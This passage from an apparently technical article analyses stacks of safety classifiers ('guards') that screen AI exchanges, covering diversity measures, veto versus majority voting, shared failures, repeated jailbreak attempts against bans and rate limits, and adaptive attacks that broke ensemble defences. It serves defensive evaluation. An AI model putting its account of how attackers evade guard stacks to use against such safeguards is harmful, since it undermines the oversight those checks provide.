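A diversity measure can also correlate strongly with accuracy across thousands of ensembles yet lead to the wrong choice in a particular case. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues list all 28 patterns in which three classifiers can each be right on six of ten inputs in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* The majority vote is right on more than six inputs in 12 of the patterns and on fewer than six in five others. The table shows the majority vote's best and worst cases, with guards as the classifiers and attacks as the inputs.

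| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| All three guards catch | 0 | 4 |
| Exactly two catch | 9 (three for each pair) | 0 |
| Exactly one catches | 0 | 6 (two for each guard) |
| None catches | 1 | 0 |
| Q for every pair | −0.5 | 0.33 |
| Caught by majority vote | 9 | 4 |
| Caught under a veto | 9 | 10 |

In pattern A, any two guards both catch three attacks, each catches another three alone, and both miss one. Their Q is therefore (3 × 1 − 3 × 3)/(3 × 1 + 3 × 3), or −0.5. In pattern B, any two guards both catch four attacks, each catches another two alone, and both miss two, so their Q is (4 × 2 − 2 × 2)/(4 × 2 + 2 × 2), or 0.33.

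Pattern A is more diverse than pattern B on all ten measures, and it is much better under a majority vote. Under a veto, B is better because at least one of its guards catches each attack. A developer who chose A for its diversity would let one attack in ten through.

Two other patterns from the same list, here called C and D, have exactly the same pairwise counts as B.

| Pattern | All three catch | Exactly two | Exactly one | None | Majority vote | Veto |
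|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Nine of the ten measures have the same value for all three patterns. The exception is coincident failure diversity, which is 0.75 for C, 0.64 for D and 0.50 for B. It ranks the patterns correctly for a majority vote and in reverse order for a veto.

A short calculation explains why the two rules move in opposite directions. A majority vote misses an attack when at least two guards miss it. Adding up the double faults of the three pairs counts an attack once if exactly two guards miss it, but three times if all of them do. So

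attacks missed by the majority = total double faults of the three pairs − 2 × attacks missed by all three.

The total is 6 in patterns B, C and D, so each additional attack that all three guards miss lets the majority vote catch two more of the others. A majority vote does best when the guards' errors are concentrated on a few attacks that it would miss anyway, while a veto does best when the errors are spread out so that no attack gets past every guard. Pairwise counts do not distinguish these two cases.

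### What the measures leave out

*An analysis of diversity measures* (Tang, Suganthan and Yao, 2006) shows that the disagreement, double fault, Kohavi-Wolpert variance, κ, generalised diversity and difficulty measures all lose information in the same way.

Let l be the number of members, out of L, that get a particular input wrong. On that input, l(L − l) pairs of members disagree, and in l(l − 1)/2 pairs both members fail. Over all inputs, the totals of these two counts depend only on the sum of l and the sum of l². The members' average accuracy determines the sum of l, so for a given average accuracy, each of the six measures depends only on the sum of l². That sum is 18 in pattern A and 24 in patterns B, C and D.

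At a fixed average accuracy, all six measures indicate the most diversity when the same number of members misclassify each input. This arrangement also makes the smallest margin (with equal votes, the share of members that are right minus the share that are wrong) as large as possible, which explains why diversity might be worth seeking.

But the ideal usually can't be reached, because l has to be a whole number. When it isn't reached, greater diversity does not always raise the smallest margin. Pattern A is more diverse than B, yet its smallest margin is −1, compared with −⅓ for B. A margin of −1 on an attack means that every guard misses it, and only those attacks get past a veto.

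Tang and colleagues also tried choosing classifiers by their diversity. For each of 11 datasets, they trained 300 classifiers, started with the one that had the lowest training error, and repeatedly added whichever classifier most increased a given measure of diversity, until they had 150. The ensemble's majority vote beat a single classifier of the same type on only two datasets, and those gains were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. On a heart disease dataset, ensembles chosen for disagreement had an error rate of 26.2%, compared with 16.4% for a single classifier.

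This was a severe test because nothing kept inaccurate classifiers out after the first choice. Choosing by disagreement favors a classifier like candidate Y for being wrong where the others are right. Ensembles chosen by double fault, which doesn't favor such errors, had an error rate of 16.5% on the same data, about the same as the single classifier.

### Diversity as a part of the error

A different approach is to start from the error itself and work out what diversity contributes to it. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, do this for a wide range of losses. They consider what would happen if a developer trained the same ensemble many times on different samples of data. A member's bias is the error of its central prediction across these runs, and its variance is how much its predictions scatter around that centre. Diversity is how much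 the members scatter around the ensemble's prediction within a run, averaged over the runs. Then

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make. The diversity term is Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity, averaged over training sets. The formula is exact for squared error when the ensemble averages its members' predictions, and for cross-entropy when it averages their logits. Other losses require different kinds of averaging.

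Maximizing diversity does not necessarily minimize an ensemble's error. Diversity is always subtracted in the error decomposition, but changes that increase it usually affect bias and variance too. In learner collusion, for example, the learners' predictions shift in ways that cancel in the average, which raises bias and diversity by the same amount and leaves the ensemble no better.

Wood and colleagues estimated bias, variance and diversity in several experiments. When they added more decision trees to an ensemble that predicts house prices, average bias and variance stayed the same, and the whole improvement came from greater diversity. When they compared ensembles of small and larger neural networks on handwritten digits, the small networks were more diverse, but the larger ones had much lower bias and variance and made the better ensemble.

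### Why the correct answer matters

Guards make yes-or-no decisions, so the relevant loss is usually 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The formula above does not hold for 0/1 loss. Wood and colleagues instead define the effect of diversity as the members' average error minus the ensemble's error. For 0/1 loss, this effect can be negative, and they prove that it depends on the correct label under any combination rule.

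For example, suppose one of three guards flags an exchange and the other two pass it.

| Exchange | Members' average error | Majority vote's error | Veto's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | ⅔ | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless | ⅓ | 0 | 1 |

The guards disagree in the same way in both rows, but the effect of diversity changes sign with the correct label. Under a veto, it is +⅔ if the exchange is harmful and −⅔ if it is harmless. Under a majority vote, it is −⅓ if the exchange is harmful and +⅓ if it is harmless. A developer who sees guards give different yes-or-no decisions on unlabelled traffic therefore cannot tell whether the disagreement is helping. If the guards' logits are averaged instead, the gain from their spread is the same whichever label is correct.

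Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, separate the two effects for a majority vote. They show that

majority error = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity.

Good diversity is the share of all votes that are wrong but outvoted by a correct majority, so they do no harm. Bad diversity is the share that are right but outvoted by a wrong majority, so they are wasted. In pattern A, the average member error is 0.4, and good diversity of 0.3 lowers the majority error to 0.1. Pattern B has no good diversity, and bad diversity of 0.2 raises the majority error from 0.4 to 0.6.

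A similar calculation for a veto gives a simpler result. All disagreement is good on attacks, because one correct decision is enough, and bad on harmless exchanges, because one wrong decision overrides the others. In pattern B, the votes wasted under majority voting catch the last six attacks under a veto.

A diversity measure calculated over harmful and harmless exchanges together therefore mixes a benefit with a drawback. In a typical test set with many more harmless exchanges than attacks, the measure could mostly reflect the drawback.

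### The case for diversity

Differences between members still matter. An ensemble of identical classifiers cannot improve on one of them, whatever the combination rule. In Wood and colleagues' house-price experiment, diversity accounted for all of the ensemble's improvement. Kuncheva and Whitaker conclude that the general motivation for building diverse classifiers is correct, and that the unsolved problem is how to measure diversity usefully. In their second experiment, every measure had a threshold beyond which a majority vote was sure to beat its members, even when some pairs of members were much more dependent than others.

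A diversity measure can also predict ensemble accuracy well when combined with the members' average accuracy. Lim and Durrant (2020), in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, use the average correlation between members as the diversity measure. Their model treats the members' answers like draws from an urn of black and white balls. After each draw, the ball goes back with extra balls of the same colour, so one member's error makes the next member's error more likely. The correlation determines how many balls to add.

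Lim and Durrant tested the model on simulated data and six real datasets, including handwritten digits and film reviews, with ensembles of 100 or 250 classifiers. The model closely predicted the accuracy of the majority vote for several kinds of classifier. The ρ measure worked best, while Q tended to overestimate how much the members agreed.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because Kuncheva and Whitaker compared each diversity measure alone with accuracy. The model also assumes that all members are equally accurate and that errors accumulate as in the urn, which supplies the information that pairwise counts leave out. These assumptions are reasonable for a large ensemble whose members come from the same random procedure, but less so for a stack of three guards that differ in design and quality.

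Patterns B, C and D show how much the prediction depends on this assumption. The guards in all three patterns have an accuracy of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.17. In the urn model, the first guard misses an attack with probability 0.4. If it does, the second misses it with probability 0.5, and if both do, the third misses it with probability 0.57. All three guards therefore miss the same attack about 11% of the time, so the model predicts that a veto will catch 8.9 of the ten attacks and a majority vote 6.3. This is close to pattern D, but the model gives the same prediction for B, where a veto catches every attack, and for C, where a veto misses two.

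### What to measure in a veto stack

The statistic that matters for a veto stack is the share of attacks that every member misses at a fixed false-refusal rate for the whole stack. To compare stacks, the developer sets the thresholds so that each stack refuses the same share of harmless traffic, as when comparing one guard with two, and then counts the attacks that get past all the members.

Counting joint misses takes no more data than calculating a diversity measure such as Q or double fault, because both need only a record of which guards catch which attacks. Shipp and Kuncheva give similar advice for ensembles in general. They say it makes more sense to calculate accuracy directly than to try to predict it from diversity.

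The main drawback of counting joint misses directly is that they may be rare. If five of 1,000 independently chosen attacks get past every guard, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The estimate would be even less certain if the attacks included several variants of one jailbreak. A model like Lim and Durrant's could give a less variable estimate, but only by making assumptions about the attacks that matter most.

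A developer choosing a new guard can test each candidate on attacks that have already beaten the existing stack and measure what share it catches. Candidate X catches six in ten, and candidate Y catches four in ten. If adding the new guard means raising the other guards' thresholds to keep false refusals constant, the developer also has to retest the attacks the stack used to catch.

Diversity measures are still useful for finding out why a stack performs badly. Tang and colleagues consider the existing measures good enough for generating varied candidates and for showing how an ensemble's members relate to one another. If many attacks get past every guard, the double faults for each pair can show which guards most often miss the same attacks, and the developer might replace one of those with a different kind.

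## What changes when an adversary chooses the inputs?

A count of the attacks that every guard misses measures how a stack performs on one collection of attacks, but an attacker can send others. Engineers met a milder form of this problem decades ago in systems that run several versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than expected, even though nobody was choosing inputs to make them fail. An attacker makes the problem worse by searching for inputs that every guard misses.

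### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If the versions fail independently, the vote should almost never be wrong. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

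Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate across all 27 was about 0.07%. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once.

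Some pairs did far worse than the average. Version 8 failed on 323 tests, and version 20, from the other university, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, we would expect less than one shared failure. Although version 20 gave the right answer on 99.9% of all tests, it was useless as a backup for version 8.

The shared mistakes were often subtle. One part of the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

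Knight and Leveson tested one fairly short program, and they say that other programs might behave differently and that N-version programming can still be worthwhile, though less so than the independence calculation predicts. Some of the method's supporters criticized the experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method is attracting interest again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, language models have made extra versions cheap.

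### Why hard inputs cause shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. For each input x, let θ(x) (theta) be the share of all the programs that programmers might have written that would fail on x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

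joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than independent ones would.

The same calculation works for guards trained separately by the same method, where θ(x) is the chance that such a guard misses attack x. In each row of the table, a guard misses 10% of attacks on average.

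| Chance that a guard misses an attack | Both miss, ordinary mix | Both miss, hardest attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every attack | 1% | 1% |
| 0 for half of attacks, 0.2 for the other half | 2% | 4% |
| 0 for seven in eight attacks, 0.8 for the eighth | 8% | 64% |

In the second row, both guards miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the hard half and none of the easy half, which gives 2% overall. Although the correlation between their misses is only 0.11, an attacker who sends only hard attacks gets past both guards 4% of the time, four times the 1% that a developer would get by multiplying the guards' overall miss rates. With three such guards, the attacker's rate is 0.8%, eight times the 0.1% that the developer would calculate. A third guard still helps, but it makes the developer's estimate too low by a larger factor.

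Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive independently from a fixed "usage distribution", the frequency of each kind of input in normal use. An attacker replaces that distribution with another. A developer who knew θ for every possible prompt could still calculate the miss rate under any attack, but a test set gives only a rough estimate of θ for the kinds of prompt it contains.

The 4% figure also applies to an attacker who knows which kind of prompt is hard but not which particular prompts will work. A trained guard normally gives the same exchange the same score every time, so an attacker who finds a prompt that gets past both guards can reuse it until the developer changes something.

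When guards decide by majority vote, adding more of them can make detection worse on hard inputs. If three guards each independently have a 0.6 chance of missing an attack, the majority misses it 65% of the time, and that rate rises as the developer adds guards. If any one guard can veto an input, the attack gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 22% of the time, and each new guard lowers that rate.

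The model also assumes that all versions come from the same development process. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends it to versions built by different methods and shows that this reduces simultaneous failures. Suppose guard A misses 18% of one half of all attacks and 2% of the other half, while guard B does the reverse. Each misses 10% on average, but together they miss 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%, of either half, so an attacker gains nothing by concentrating on one half. Complementary guards can therefore withstand a change in the mix of attacks, as long as there is no third kind that both often miss.

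### Diversity as a security measure

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied these models to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of an attack. They argue, against some security specialists, that probability applies to deliberate attacks because it describes the defender's uncertainty, even though the attacker may know exactly what is coming. They accept that the pattern changes once an attacker discovers a weakness, since intruders may then exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it.

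They distinguish three ways to make defences fail at different times:

- Separation keeps the defences away from shared causes of failure, for instance by having different teams build them. Independent failures are the best result it can aim for. OpenAI's separate training of GPT-5.6's refusals and its classifiers is an example.
- Forced diversity makes the defences different on purpose, such as by using different algorithms. This can in principle make their failures negatively correlated, but the designer does not know in advance which attacks each will miss. Pairing a probe on a model's activations with a text classifier comes close to this.
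- Tailored diversity makes each defence especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. Training a guard on the attacks that the rest of the stack missed is an attempt at this.

Only tailored diversity requires the designer to know which threats get through. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately on each category of attack, because attackers control the mix. An invented example, in which two guards miss attacks independently within each category, shows what an overall average can hide.

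| Kind of attack | Share of test set | Guard A misses | Guard B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 60% | 2% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Role-play | 35% | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Disguised requests | 5% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Whole test set | 100% | 10.7% | 12.7% | 1.8% |

The guards share a weakness to disguised requests, and an attacker who sends only those gets past both guards 30% of the time. The pair still looks almost independent on the whole test set, where the correlation between their misses is below 0.05, because most of the set consists of attacks on which the guards complement each other well.

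How much work redundancy adds for an attacker depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's 13 root name servers as an example. If each server has a different password, guessing all of them takes 13 times as much work as guessing one. But if all 13 have the same software defect, breaking into all of them takes little more work than breaking into one. Guards fine-tuned from the same language model could similarly share defects.

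### Repeated attempts

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If each attempt gets past the whole stack with probability q, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The table applies this to guards that each miss 10% of attacks. The last column assumes the attacker can keep trying, but each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of success before a ban is then q/(q + 0.05(1 − q)).

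| Stack | Joint miss rate q | Average attempts to succeed | Success within 100 attempts | Success before a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 10% | 10 | over 99.9% | 69% |
| Two guards, correlation 0.3 | 3.7% | 27 | 98% | 43% |
| Two independent guards | 1% | 100 | 63% | 17% |
| Three independent guards | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 2% |

Reducing the correlation between two guards from 0.3 to zero means an attacker needs nearly four times as many attempts on average. But if a single attempt has any chance of beating both guards, the chance of at least one success approaches 100% as the attempts continue. With 1,000 attempts, an attacker beats the two independent guards more than 99.9% of the time.

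Limiting the attacker's overall chance of success requires something that stops the attempts, such as bans. With bans, making the guards independent reduces that chance from 43% to 17%. Without bans, it falls from 98% to 63%, a much smaller relative reduction. But the attacker may be able to open new accounts. With ten accounts, the chance of beating the independent guards rises from 17% to 84%. Bans then mainly mean that the attacker needs more accounts rather than more attempts, so their value depends on how hard accounts are to get.

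Rate limits give the developer time to find and close a gap. An attacker limited to ten attempts a day gets 30 attempts if the developer takes three days to spot the campaign and close the gap. The attacker's chance of success is then 26% against the independent guards and 68% against the correlated pair. The developer can also treat blocked attempts as a warning, even when each is harmless in itself, but only if a person or a system is watching for patterns across conversations.

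Real attempts are not independent. The formula underestimates attackers that build on what has already worked, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's search program does. But a hundred rewordings of one bad idea may all fail for the same reason, and then the formula overestimates the attacker's chances. Suppose half of attackers use a technique that works on 2% of attempts and the rest use one that never works. The average rate is still 1%, but only 43% of attackers succeed within 100 attempts, and the share can never exceed half unless some attackers change technique.

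The rates in the table are also much higher than those of a well-defended production system. In Anthropic's paid test of its probe-based system, testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries. If that were the true rate and the queries were independent, an attacker would need about 137,000 queries for an even chance of success. An automated search could send that many much more easily than a person typing prompts, unless the developer limits the number of queries.

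All these limits apply only to attempts the developer can see. Someone with a copy of the guards, or of similar ones, can search privately and send only the prompts that worked. Researchers have also shown that staged attacks can get past pipelines of language-model guards, so adding guards may not increase the work needed to beat a stack as much as the independence calculation suggests.

### Early tests on image classifiers

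Researchers tested ensembles of image classifiers against adaptive attackers several years before they tested guards. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that earlier work had evaluated diversity measures only on ordinary inputs, under assumptions that fail when someone is attacking.

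He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. In one test, which closely resembles a veto stack, they combined three published detectors of adversarial examples and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The attacker knew how all three detectors worked.

Without detectors, the attacker had to change an image by an average distance of 0.11 to fool the classifier. With all three detectors, the distance rose to 0.18, a 60% increase, but the changes were still invisible. To evade all three, the researchers treated them as one detector whose score was the highest of the three, and searched for images that kept that score low.

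He and colleagues also built images to beat one detector and checked how often they beat the others.

| Detector the attack was built for | Also fooled Gong's | Also fooled Metzen's | Also fooled Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's | 21% | 18% | – |

They say this overlap is one reason combining the detectors helped so little. In the bottom row, however, images built to beat Feinman's detector usually failed against the other two, so a developer testing only with those images would have thought the three detectors complemented one another well. An attacker who targeted all three from the start still beat them. When attacks designed for one guard rarely beat the others, developers learn little about how hard it is to design an attack that beats the whole stack.

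The other two defences combined parts designed to work together. One compared a classifier's answers on an image with its answers on simplified copies, and the other combined a general classifier with specialists in commonly confused categories. He et al. beat both on every image they tried. The ensemble of specialists did add some protection, since fooling it took changes 81% larger than fooling a single classifier. The tests used at most 100 images from each dataset.

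Researchers then tried training networks to differ in ways that should make attacks harder. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* that making accurate networks differ in their errors would reduce accuracy too much. Their method instead lets all the networks agree on the correct label and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong ones. If one network's second choice for a picture of a cat is "dog" and another's is "frog", a change that makes the first answer "dog" should be less likely to fool the second.

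Pang and colleagues reported that an ensemble trained this way was 48.4% accurate on altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) attacked the same trained networks with the same limit on how much each pixel could change.

| Attack | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test, 10 search steps | 48% |
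| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different search method added | 5% |
| That method repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The original test did not search hard enough for inputs that would fool the ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues removed most of the ensemble's apparent robustness by running the same kind of search with more and larger steps. They removed the rest by repeating the search and adding a second method. These attacks illustrate the repeated-attempts calculation in practice, although the attempts were far from independent.

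Tramèr and colleagues broke two other ensembles. One trained each network to divide the categories into two groups in a different way, so that the networks' combined answers formed a code that could tolerate some errors. Its accuracy fell from a reported 57% to below 5%. The other took a majority vote among three networks that stored numbers at different precisions, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a defence needs a strong adaptive test before anyone can say it works, and these defences had not had one. They do not conclude that diversity is worthless.

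All these attackers could inspect the classifiers' internals and calculate which small change to each pixel would help most. People attacking a company's guards usually can't do that, and words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. The accuracy figures therefore don't apply to guards, but the warning about weak tests probably does, because it concerns how classifiers are tested, not what type they are.

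### The case for many weak defences

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue in *ATHENA* that ensembles can defend against adversarial inputs if they are large and varied enough. Each member of their ensemble transforms the image, for example by rotating it or removing noise, and then classifies the result. A change that fools a classifier on the original image may stop working after a rotation, and one that still works after a rotation may fail after noise removal. They built 72 members for handwritten digits and 22 for CIFAR-100.

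In one test, the attacker knew all 22 members and tried to fool their majority vote. The attack succeeded 7.4% of the time when the altered image could differ from the original by at most 5% (measured by the overall size of the change), and 71.8% of the time when the limit was 27.5%. Attacks at the higher limit took 170 times as long per image as an attack on an undefended classifier, and a person could notice the changes. In a similar test on handwritten digits, a separate detector caught 89.8% of the altered images.

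Another test, by Meng and colleagues, is closer to an attack on a hosted guard. The attacker saw only the ensemble's final answers and had up to 5,000 queries per image to find the smallest change that would succeed. Against an ensemble of 12 members, the successful changes were about 1.4 to 16 times as large as those against the undefended classifier, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

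These results support the claim that a varied ensemble can slow an attack, but they are weaker evidence that it can stop one. Even after the 170-fold increase, the attack takes only 34 seconds per image. The attack on the majority vote targeted one member at a time with a quick one-step method, which He and colleagues had warned can fail where a longer search succeeds. Meng and colleagues also tried attacking many members together, and this second attack succeeded more often as the attacker learned about more of them.

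They also report that ensembles with a higher diversity score made fewer errors. That score tends to rise with the size of the ensemble, so this comparison cannot separate the benefit of diversity from the benefit of having more members. The attacker in that experiment knew nothing of the ensemble and altered the images to fool the undefended classifier.

The number of members matters when applying these results to guards. Meng and colleagues say that even weak attackers can easily get around small sets of weak defences, and most stacks of guards have only a few members. Running dozens of large classifiers on every exchange would be far too expensive, although running dozens of probes on the same activations might not be. A veto is harder to defeat than a majority vote in one respect, because fooling 18 of 22 members would defeat the vote but not the veto. However, a veto also adds up the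 false refusals of all 22 members.

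## Does training on attacks that beat earlier classifiers produce robustness?

The ensembles in those tests got their variety from different designs, altered copies of the image or a reward for disagreement. A developer can instead collect the attacks that beat the classifiers so far and train the next one on them, much as AdaBoost does with ordinary mistakes. In theory, this can produce an ensemble that withstands every attack of a given kind. In experiments with image classifiers, this method has raised accuracy under attack by a few percentage points. One much larger gain disappeared when other researchers used a better attack.

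All of this work assumes an attacker who starts from an ordinary input, called the original, and may change it only within a fixed limit, for example by altering every pixel slightly. A classifier is robust on an original if it gives the right answer under every allowed change. Its robust accuracy is the share of originals on which it is robust, and its robust error is the remaining share.

Ensembles are usually compared with a single adversarially trained network. At each training step, the developer searches for a permitted change to an image that makes the current network misclassify it, then trains the network on the changed image. Because a single network can already learn from attacks that beat it, adding more members is worthwhile only if the ensemble does better.

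### When each classifier is robust on more than half

AdaBoost can reweight only the examples it has, so Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, add every change the attacker is permitted to make to each original, with the original's label. The enlarged training set may be infinite, but the number of candidate classifiers is finite because each is trained on a small subset of the originals. Altered inputs that the same candidates get wrong can share a single entry, which leaves a finite list. After enough rounds of boosting on this list, for each entry, at least five-ninths of the resulting classifiers are right. Their majority vote is then right under every permitted change to every original in the training set.

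A simpler version of the argument treats each original as one example and counts a classifier as right on it only if it is robust there. Suppose that, for every weighting of the originals, the learning method finds a classifier that is robust on more than half the weight by at least some fixed amount. Ordinary boosting then produces a vote in which, for each original, the classifiers robust on it hold more than half the votes. Those classifiers give the right answer whatever change the attacker makes, so the vote does too. If each classifier is robust on at least 60% of the weight, AdaBoost's bound implies that about 460 rounds are enough for 10,000 originals.

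Montasser and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new inputs from the same source, for any class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way). But the number of examples required may grow exponentially with the VC dimension. The method also needs a training procedure that always finds a classifier robust on a given small set of originals, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks.

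The guarantee holds only if the learner may return a classifier outside the class, such as a majority vote of the class's members. Montasser and colleagues construct classes with a VC dimension of 1 in which some classifier is perfectly robust. Yet a learner that must pick one classifier from the class can have at least a one-in-seven chance of a robust error above one in eight, however many examples it gets. This gives ensembles some theoretical support, because a vote can succeed where selecting a single classifier fails.

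With more than two categories, the condition on each classifier is milder. In *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021) put weights on pairs of an original image and one wrong label. A classifier scores −1 on a pair if it is robust on the original, +1 if some change makes it give that wrong label, and 0 otherwise. Its weighted average score must be below zero by a fixed amount. For a given weighting, a classifier that is robust on only 40% of the weight can qualify if the attacker can force the listed wrong label on less than 40%. If a learner can produce a qualifying classifier for every weighting, some weighted vote of these classifiers is perfectly robust on the training set. Abernethy and colleagues give no bound for new images because they consider the existing bounds too loose to be useful.

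Their practical method trains five networks in sequence and adds up their scores. To save memory, the search for attacks during training changes only the new network's input and keeps the earlier networks' scores for the original image. The new network therefore learns from attacks on itself, with more emphasis on original images that the earlier networks did poorly on. It does not learn from attacks that beat the earlier networks.

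The improvement in robustness was modest. On CIFAR-10, when attacks could change each colour value (0 to 255) by up to 8, an ensemble of five 32-layer networks had a robust accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 46% for a single adversarially trained 110-layer network. An ensemble of five 20-layer networks reached 45.6%. The clearer benefit was that the small networks took a fraction of the time to train.

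### When each classifier is robust on less than half

Many learners don't meet the more-than-half condition. In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) cite a best robust accuracy of about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet. Even 66% may not be enough, because boosting needs robust accuracy above half even when the images the network handles worst are given the most weight. Blum and colleagues therefore study how to use a learner that is robust on only a small share β (beta) of the original inputs, such as 10%, but rarely makes mistakes when inputs are unaltered. Their method is called β-RoBoost.

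1. Train a classifier on labelled originals.
2. Give it the option to abstain. When an input arrives, consider every original that an attacker could have turned into that input. If the classifier gives all of them the same answer, return that answer. Otherwise abstain.
3. Draw new originals and keep only those on which an attacker could make every classifier so far abstain, using a different change for each if necessary.
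4. Train the next classifier on the originals kept, and give it the same option to abstain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds, or stop early if suitable originals become too rare.
6. In use, pass each input through the classifiers in order and return the first answer that any of them gives.

An attacker can make a classifier abstain but cannot make it change its answer. The true original is always among the possible originals considered in step 2, so any answer the classifier gives is the one it would have given to the original. If the original is in the classifier's robust region, where its answer stays the same under every change considered, the attacker cannot make it abstain either.

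A stage here can make a final decision to accept or reject an input, whereas a stage of the face-detection cascade can only make a final decision to reject. Attacks determine which original inputs the next classifier trains on, but it doesn't train on altered copies unless the learning method adds them.

If each new classifier is robust on a share β of the originals it receives, each round multiplies the unprotected share by 1 − β. After ln(2/error)/β rounds, where "error" is the target robust error, the unprotected share is at most half the target. The other half allows for classifiers that misclassify the original itself, which ends the cascade. Each classifier's error on unaltered inputs can therefore be at most β times half the target. For a target robust error of 10%, this gives the following:

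| Share β on which each classifier is robust | Rounds | Permitted error on unaltered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 30 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 300 | 0.05% |

The requirement in the last column may be the hardest to meet, because it applies in every round, including late ones where only difficult originals remain. Blum and colleagues relax this requirement by combining two kinds of boosting. They first build cascades with a robust error of one third, each of which takes about 18 classifiers when β is 10%, and then combine many cascades by majority vote. Each classifier can then make errors on up to 1.7% of unaltered inputs, however low the final target is.

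The method also needs a lot of data. When β and the target error are both 10%, the bound on the number of examples is 1,200 times the number needed to train one classifier, mainly because later rounds discard most of the original examples they draw. If the learning method tolerates some wrong labels, a variant needs labeled examples only to train an initial classifier, which then labels the rest.

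### Robustness to a larger set of changes

In β-RoBoost, each classifier has to be robust to larger changes than the attacker can make. Suppose the attacker can move an input by a distance of up to 1. An altered input could have come from any original within that distance, and two of those originals can be 2 apart. The classifier abstains unless it gives all of them the same answer, so its robust region must be measured with a distance of 2.

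Blum and colleagues prove that this requirement is unavoidable. With two labels, any method that achieves a robust error of 10% against the attacker's own changes can be converted into one that is robust to the larger set on at least 45% of originals. So if a learner cannot be even slightly robust to the larger set, it cannot become highly robust to the attacker's own changes.

They also show that being robust to the attacker's own changes on half of the originals may not help. Their example has infinitely many pairs of possible originals, each with one positive and one negative member, and a midpoint that the attacker can reach from either. Only one member of each pair ever occurs, and its label is the correct one for the midpoint. A classifier that labels every original correctly and guesses at random at each midpoint is robust on half of the originals on average, but its guesses give no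 information about the midpoints' correct labels. A finite training set leaves infinitely many pairs unseen, so no learner can guarantee a robust error below one half. Under the larger set of changes, which connects the two members of each pair, this classifier is robust on none of the originals.

The positive result also requires that no permitted change alter the correct label and that the learner stay slightly robust on whatever originals remain. Someone must also carry out the check in step 2, which for text would mean considering every prompt the attacker might have started from. For images, Blum and colleagues suggest adversarially training each network at twice the attacker's distance and passing on the originals where it is not robust. They ran no experiments and left open whether neural networks trained this way would keep making progress from round to round.

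### Members that an attacker can always beat

An ensemble can be robust even if none of its members is. Suppose an attacker can change an input in three ways, and each of three classifiers is wrong on a different one. The attacker can beat any single classifier, so each has a robust error of 100%. But two classifiers are right on every change, so the majority vote is never wrong.

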